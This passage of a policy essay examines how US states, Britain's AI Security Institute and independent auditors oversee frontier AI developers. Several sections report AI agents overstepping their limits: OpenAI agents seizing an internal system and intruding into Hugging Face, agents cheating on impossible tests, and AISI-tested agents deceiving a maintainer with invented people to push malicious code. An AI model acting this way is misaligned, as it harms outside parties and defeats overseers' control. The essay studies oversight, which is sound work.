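On 17 November, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET). It will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in James's office and draft policy proposals, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit and was still recruiting other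 staff six weeks before the law takes effect.

Catastrophic risk will be only part of ASSET's work. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) lists digital scams and privacy among the unit's subjects, and from June 2027 the unit will also enforce new protections for children who use chatbots. Cases with identifiable victims may well take priority over a deficient safety document. But the unit need not depend entirely on what DIGIT forwards. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes how James urged AI workers in September to report dangerous or illegal practices through the office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints.

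### What the public may not see

The public can read a developer's safety framework and its reports on new models, but the developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

California, New York and Illinois keep incident reports and summaries of internal risks secret by exempting them from public records laws. The public will get only an annual report from each state with anonymous, combined information about incidents. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by January 2029.

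California's legislature explained in SB 53 that it kept the reports confidential because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A precise account of how a model got past its controls could help someone make it happen again. Developers may also report doubtful cases more readily if they don't expect the reports to become public.

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) criticises the exemption for keeping the reports from the public. Secrecy also protects the office from scrutiny. If DIGIT received an alarming report and did nothing, the developer's customers, journalists and most legislators would not know. Californians cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face accident.

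The security argument justifies withholding technical details, at least until the developer has fixed the problem, but it is a much weaker reason to permanently conceal that a particular company had an incident. New York could be somewhat more open under the present law. DIGIT's annual report may include any information the office considers relevant to safety, as long as it does not compromise security or trade secrets, so the report could describe individual cases and their lessons without naming the companies.

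### A vague promise, faithfully kept

Suppose a developer with $3 billion in revenue publishes a framework promising to consider serious risks before each release and to take suitable precautions. Each time, a committee of executives discusses the risks and approves the model. The company has done what it promised and described its practice truthfully.

An attorney general could not accuse this company of breaking its framework or making false statements, only of failing to publish a "compliant document". That would be easy to prove if the framework omitted one of the ten topics, such as the protection of unreleased models. But if the company wrote one bland sentence on each topic, the case would depend on the wording of the law.

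SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, and Illinois uses the same word. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also uses "in detail" when explaining the requirement. Lawyers disagree about how much this adds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' framework duties as identical. ZwillGen, another law firm, thinks SB 53 already requires more detail than some companies' existing safety protocols may contain.

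The company would probably escape a penalty in California if it had covered every topic, though the state could argue otherwise based on ZwillGen's reading. Its position in New York is worse, because one sentence on cybersecurity is hardly a detailed description. DIGIT could remove most of the doubt by using its rulemaking power to specify what a framework must contain. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check compliance every year from 2028 but will have to apply the same loose wording.

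The laws also give developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits to a particular test before each release risks a penalty if it skips the test, whereas a promise of "suitable" testing is hard to break. A developer may also weaken a strict commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Defenders of the approach reply that legislators do not know enough to write the tests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to keep technical tests out of statutes, which are slow to amend, but a weaker reason to deny an office like DIGIT the power to set and revise minimum requirements.

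### California's first year

Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that in implementing SB 53 California must still decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the policy should cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They see the law partly as a way of gathering evidence. Strict rules adopted too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm, so California first requires companies to disclose what they know.

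Ziosi and colleagues describe the method as "trust but verify", meaning that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and public bodies check what the companies claim. But a year earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

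The text of SB 53 supports the critics. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect developers or demand the test results behind their summaries. The Carnegie report partly agrees with the critics, calling on California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Three of the people who wrote or advised on the report have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law: the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

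The report's summary, published in November 2026, mentions no enforcement action under SB 53. New York and Illinois cannot have brought any because their laws have not yet taken effect. The absence of lawsuits does not prove that developers comply, since an attorney general may never have received evidence of a violation. The first annual report on incidents, due in January, should at least show whether developers are reporting any.

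### Washington and the states

The federal government has so far asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none of those described here is law. In July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. A September bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a federal AI Safety Board.

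Others in Washington want to stop the states from regulating. Congress considered a ban on state enforcement of AI laws as part of the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the 2025 tax and spending law, but dropped it. State attorneys general from both parties had opposed the ban, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and announcing an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it.

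An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to convince a court that the law is invalid, and overriding state AI laws generally would require an act of Congress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes such an act as the federal government's stated goal. Congress has not passed one, and SB 53 is still in force.

The White House defends the policy by citing the burden on companies. An official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility". The Daily Herald reported that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation.

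The patchwork argument is not very persuasive against these three laws. They share their main definitions, and the law firm Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on compliance, expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois until the audits begin. Companies will still have to meet different deadlines and pay fees to two states. The argument would be stronger if more states passed laws with conflicting definitions or safety requirements.

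The states have also prepared for federal rules. California and New York may accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal standard. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole Act by following a federal standard, but only if that standard requires independent audits, so the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June would not be enough.

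## Bodies that test and investigate but cannot punish

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of dangerous incidents but cannot inspect the developers that send them. Government testing institutes specialise in evaluating AI models, often before release, and accident investigators specialise in finding out why something went wrong. The best-known accident investigator, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), deals with crashes, not AI. Neither kind of body can fine a company or withdraw its product, but they differ greatly in what they can demand.

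### Testing institutes

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, and counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

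AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It gets access through voluntary agreements, an arrangement that Cavanaugh and Camilleri write has been under threat. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Clark, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. In a written answer in April 2026, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions.

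AISI can test some models without the developer's consent. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so AISI needed no permission to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that their hacking ability matched that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It could also test a closed model already on sale. But only the developer can provide an unreleased model, or a version without the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI wants unfiltered versions because they reveal the most a model can do. A developer that resents a critical evaluation can refuse to give AISI early access to its next model.

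This dependence has not stopped AISI from publishing unwelcome results. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI had no power to make OpenAI change the model, and outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has held back other results.

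### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Most countries with a testing institute have made the same choice as Britain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places where no company trains the most advanced models, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India and Brazil. Its counts therefore leave out the United States and China.

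Five researchers, with help from AI, searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They extracted provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded the provision as absent. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

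Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The other ten are the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK. Schwab and colleagues also report a smaller share, five of nine, of dedicated AI regulators that lack enforcement powers. All five are safety or testing institutes, which most people would not call regulators.

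Developers have few legal duties to submit to testing either. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in a South Korean law. (The study's abstract mentions only the EU, which conflicts with its detailed findings.) Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some offer a choice between the two.

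Schwab and colleagues did not choose their sample at random, and they coded powers as written, without observing how companies respond. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a body without formal powers may have more influence in Japan than the count suggests. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps the EU look complete, but that does not explain why ten other institutes lack enforcement powers. Governments seem to have built testing capacity first and put off imposing duties.

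### What an accident investigator can demand

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates aircraft crashes and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the NTSB can investigate without an airline's consent. Its staff can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas, which courts will enforce.

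Aircraft manufacturers and airlines usually take part in a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation because they know the equipment, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. It publishes its view of the probable cause and its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days. US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although claimants can use facts its investigators collected.

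The NTSB can therefore compel but cannot punish, whereas AISI can do neither. People who cite aviation to defend weak testing institutes tend to overlook this difference. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI, though the Senate bill of September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion by its own models, OpenAI gave most of the following dates:

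- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline and resumed the tests two days later.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
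- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected this activity with the intrusion and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI noticed something was wrong. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

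Authorities depended on the companies to tell them what had happened. The Commission says OpenAI told it before telling the public, but OpenAI identified its own role only on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it can't have given the Commission much warning of that role. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, was still asking in September what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

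If the agents had attacked nobody outside OpenAI, the authorities might have learned nothing. One commentary, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, says outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because of the attack on Hugging Face. The dates partly support this, because the public heard about the 5 July compromise only after the attack.

#### Who investigated, and on what access

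Hugging Face investigated its own systems and had published a 23-page report by 29 July, when OpenAI's latest update was seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also investigated itself, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike, and its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the work. It also invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On 26 August OpenAI published 37 pages, and METR and Redwood published 91 (Fortune, 2026).

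METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's infrastructure themselves.

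METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the design of the test. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded everything after 13 July, including the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

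| | NTSB investigation | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The board | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| Access to evidence | By law, with subpoenas | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share |
| Control of the published text | The board | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Funding | Federal government | No fee from OpenAI, but free use of its models |

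Within these limits, METR established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from cases it marked.

The method of analysis was a more serious weakness. The material was far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

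Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). The comparison is fair on the investigation's scope but less fair to OpenAI on access, because no law required the company to let anyone in, and it gave METR more data than the investigators had at first.

#### Who bore the cost

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and had begun reconstructing it with its own open-source models before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI later helped with the reconstruction and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models' hacking abilities (OpenAI, 2026). Its public statement on the incident does not mention compensation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*,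 Stan (2026) treats these credits as a problem for independence because OpenAI was supplying the means to investigate its own agents.

US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, then sent OpenAI 16 questions for a subcommittee investigation, with answers due by 1 October, IAPP reported. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, had set a deadline of 24 September in a separate letter, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senate committees can subpoena a company that does not cooperate, but they investigate an accident only if a senator takes an interest. Whitford (2026) argues in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* that the US lacks a response to serious testing incidents that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

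### Should the investigator be unable to punish?

The usual argument for separating investigation from punishment is that companies speak more freely to someone who cannot fine them. Aviation offers some evidence for this. In the 1970s the FAA wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of a regulator that could suspend their licences, so the FAA had NASA collect the reports. OpenAI's treatment of METR also supports the argument. The company let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, and METR found the company's researchers forthcoming.

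But METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledged that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. METR felt this pressure because it needed an invitation, and an investigator with subpoena power would not have felt it in the same way.

A company can still be fined over what an investigator finds, even if the investigator cannot impose fines itself. Attorneys general and claimants' lawyers can read a published report, so the company's own lawyers will advise caution in answering any investigator's questions. US law partly addresses this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. METR could not offer OpenAI that protection. An AI investigator would probably need a similar rule, limited to its conclusions so that injured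 people could still use the facts.

Supporters of separating investigation from punishment also expect it to produce findings about causes. A regulator asks whether a company broke a rule, and under California's SB 53 a developer can have a serious accident without breaking any. METR could ask why agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. It traced much of the trouble to tests that were accidentally impossible to pass, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. That finding is useful to every developer that runs such tests.

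However, METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or why OpenAI's safeguards failed, and other developers would need to know both to prevent it from happening again. An investigator that cannot impose penalties is free to look for causes only if the company cannot exclude some of them from the investigation beforehand.

Critics of separation object that companies can ignore findings that have no consequences. Schwab and colleagues note that neither the British nor the Japanese institute can compel a change to a model, whatever its tests reveal. OpenAI promised better containment and monitoring after the intrusion, so publicity had some effect. But the company chose the remedies, and METR could not judge them under its terms.

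In aviation, the FAA can turn a recommendation into a binding rule, and if it declines, the public can read why. AISI has no such partner for general-purpose models. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British regulation, including no statutory powers to obtain access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government announced plans in October for changes to legislation and a new incident response, but these had not yet been carried out.

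The objection is therefore strongest against a tester that works alone. It does not follow that the same body must both investigate and punish, as Europe's AI Office can. The Office can enforce directly on the basis of its findings, but developers may have lawyers vet every answer they give it. Its powers are too new for anyone to know whether developers tell it less than they tell AISI.

### When the tester causes the accident

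AISI had an accident of its own a week after OpenAI's announcement, during an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Its staff had given the agents internet access and, with the developers' permission, switched off the models' filters against misuse.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that several cases came close to causing it.

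The agents' actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. They informed GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and contacted other people affected before publishing an account of the incident.

AISI admitted that nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, that some tasks wrongly appeared impossible, and that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had also had a warning on 21 July, when it published research that found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations and OpenAI disclosed how far its own agents had gone to cheat.

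Blame is harder to divide here than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic built the model that deceived people, but AISI removed its filters, connected it to the internet and gave it no instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI was effectively the deployer, and it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

AISI led the investigation into itself, working with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it tests and whose goodwill it needs. It also planned an independent review by METR, whose scope the two were still discussing when AISI published its account. METR would again be examining an organisation that had invited it and helped to set the questions.

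AISI is part of the government, so unlike any developer it answers to ministers and through them to Parliament. This accountability worked poorly in the summer of 2026. A week before the accident, the government announced that it was abolishing the technology ministry and moving AI policy and dealings with the institute to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). In September the chair of the Commons business committee complained that AISI had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The committee had asked in July as part of an inquiry into AI and work, so AISI was not trying to avoid questions about the accident, but the delay suggests that Parliament could not count on a prompt answer from the institute.

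AISI published more about its mistakes than anyone could have forced it to, including the number of runs and the decisions that went wrong. It followed up in October with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did and a description of new security measures. A less candid institute could have withheld most of this, so a public investigator for AI accidents would need authority over government laboratories as well as companies. The NTSB has comparable authority in aviation, where it investigates crashes of government aircraft, except those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

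## What an independent audit of a developer can establish

An independent auditor can check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard before anything has gone wrong, whereas METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI after an accident. The auditor uses non-public evidence, much as a financial auditor checks a company's published accounts against its bank records. Investors rely on the financial auditor's opinion without seeing those records.

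In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose similar audits for companies that develop the most advanced models. The auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage works for AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems. Some of them could therefore gain from the demand for audits that they want to create.

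Other kinds of check can look like an audit. Suppose a developer promises that its model will not help anyone break into computer networks.

- In an *evaluation*, testers would measure how often the model helps when they ask it to.
- In a *red-team exercise*, testers would play the part of attackers and search for ways round the model's refusals.
- In an *internal review*, the developer's own staff would check the work. They may know the model better than any outsider, but their employer wants to sell it.
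- A *certificate* would record that somebody found a standard met on a certain date, usually without giving the evidence.
- In an *audit*, outsiders would establish whether the promise is true and whether the company followed the standard. They could use the test results, but they would also ask whether the company tested the version it now sells and whether it left out bad results.

People often use "evaluation", "audit" and "verification" loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" for any of the three when an outsider does it. A company that announces an "audit" may mean any of these, so a reader needs to know which standard the auditor applied and what evidence it saw.

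### A model, a product or a whole company

An audit of a model covers what the model can do and how it behaves. An audit of a product also covers the software around the model, such as filters, and how customers use the product. An audit of a company also covers its security, the unreleased models its staff use, and how its managers decide that a model is safe enough.

An auditor of OpenAI's products would probably have missed the risk that led to the intrusion into Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. An auditor of that model could have reported that it was good at hacking, which OpenAI was trying to measure. Neither auditor would have looked at what staff do when a test goes wrong, although OpenAI's on-call staff had let this test continue after an alert. An auditor of the whole company could have asked months earlier who had the authority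 to stop a test, and on what grounds.

For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. The social harms category would include the conduct alleged in the Raine case, which the state laws on catastrophic risk do not cover.

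### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both give a developer a clean report after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would help readers judge how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, so readers of a lower-level report must assume that the company was honest to some degree.

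| Level | Access and evidence | What readers must still assume | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The company's information is accurate and complete | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | The company's records are genuine and nothing important is missing | Within reach; the near-term goal for leading developers |
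| AAL-3 | More direct checks, across the full range of relevant systems and processes | The company is not deceiving the auditors in ways they cannot detect | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct evidence to rule out significant deception | Little about the company's honesty | No |

The evidence could include a model's internal workings, records of its training, the allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would see more of it at the higher levels. They might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

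A developer might claim that its model weights are protected against theft. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might read the security policy for the servers that run one model, study the company's own test results and question the head of security. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might also interview engineers, check the records of who has copied the weights, and have specialists attempt a break-in. The AAL-2 audit would also cover research teams and contractors who can reach the weights by other routes.

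For AAL-3, the auditor might trace every known copy and collect evidence directly from the machines, so that the company could not select or tidy it first. For AAL-4, the auditor would need to be able to find a hidden copy or forged records even if senior managers had organised the deception.

A customer who reads a clean AAL-1 report can conclude that a competent outsider found no serious fault in the protections the company described for that system. Ruling out a badly protected copy of the weights on a research server would take something like an AAL-3 audit, which nobody can yet carry out. Even an AAL-4 audit could not show that the weights are safe from everyone, since measures that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. The auditor would therefore have to ask the company, before starting, which attackers it wants to guard against.

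Audit conclusions can go out of date within days. If a developer moves its model weights to a new data centre the week after an audit, the report describes a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

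### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. Large frontier developers must retain an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

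The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate.

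The Act limits the audit to one section, though Levi and colleagues describe it as a check on the developer's obligations under the Act. That section covers the safety framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risks and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, but an auditor might still discover an unreported incident because the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

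The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed rules of this kind, but auditors of AI developers do not. CDT notes that researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The first auditors in Illinois will therefore have to work out much of the method themselves.

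The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who carried out the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe their methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

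The emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted version. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. Brundage and colleagues would instead show the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The Illinois arrangement is hard to justify on security grounds, because the state already receives confidential incident reports and has to protect them. An attorney general who cannot read the passage on how a company guards its model weights will have difficulty deciding whether the company broke the law.

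The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. An attorney general could use a finding of non-compliance to start a case. A developer that doesn't get an audit risks the same penalties as for other violations of the Act.

### The White House accord

The leading developers may have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

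The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies later agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company has promised to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

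A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the pledges set no date by which the auditor must finish. The companies will write the internal standards themselves, a month after the auditors are due to be hired. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as an instruction to "police yourselves".

Anthropic's September pledge may also not require an auditor in the strict sense. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a promise to work with external "auditors or evaluators". Anthropic already works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so it may have little left to do by 31 December if evaluators count. If the pledge does require a strict audit, the company must first settle what standard the auditor should apply.

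The accord could still matter because it covers companies that might otherwise have waited until 2028, and because a company that publicly misses a date it agreed with the White House will have to explain why. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering turning the commitments into binding regulation. Until it does, a company that hires no auditor faces embarrassment but does not break any rule in the accord.

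### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 illustrates what outsiders can find out when a developer cooperates. METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix dangers. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant acceleration but said it was less than a factor of two.

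METR's team worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to a METR summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the team saw data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

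This was more than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. The review covered a single question and comes closest to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR looked well beyond Anthropic's public statements, but it still had to trust that the records were genuine.

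#### What METR concluded

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

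Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher average estimate for their own work, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

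METR also compared the August risk report with a private version, which expressed more doubt. Testing Anthropic's models, however thoroughly, could not have revealed this difference. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

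The comparison mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede that METR was right about July.

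#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

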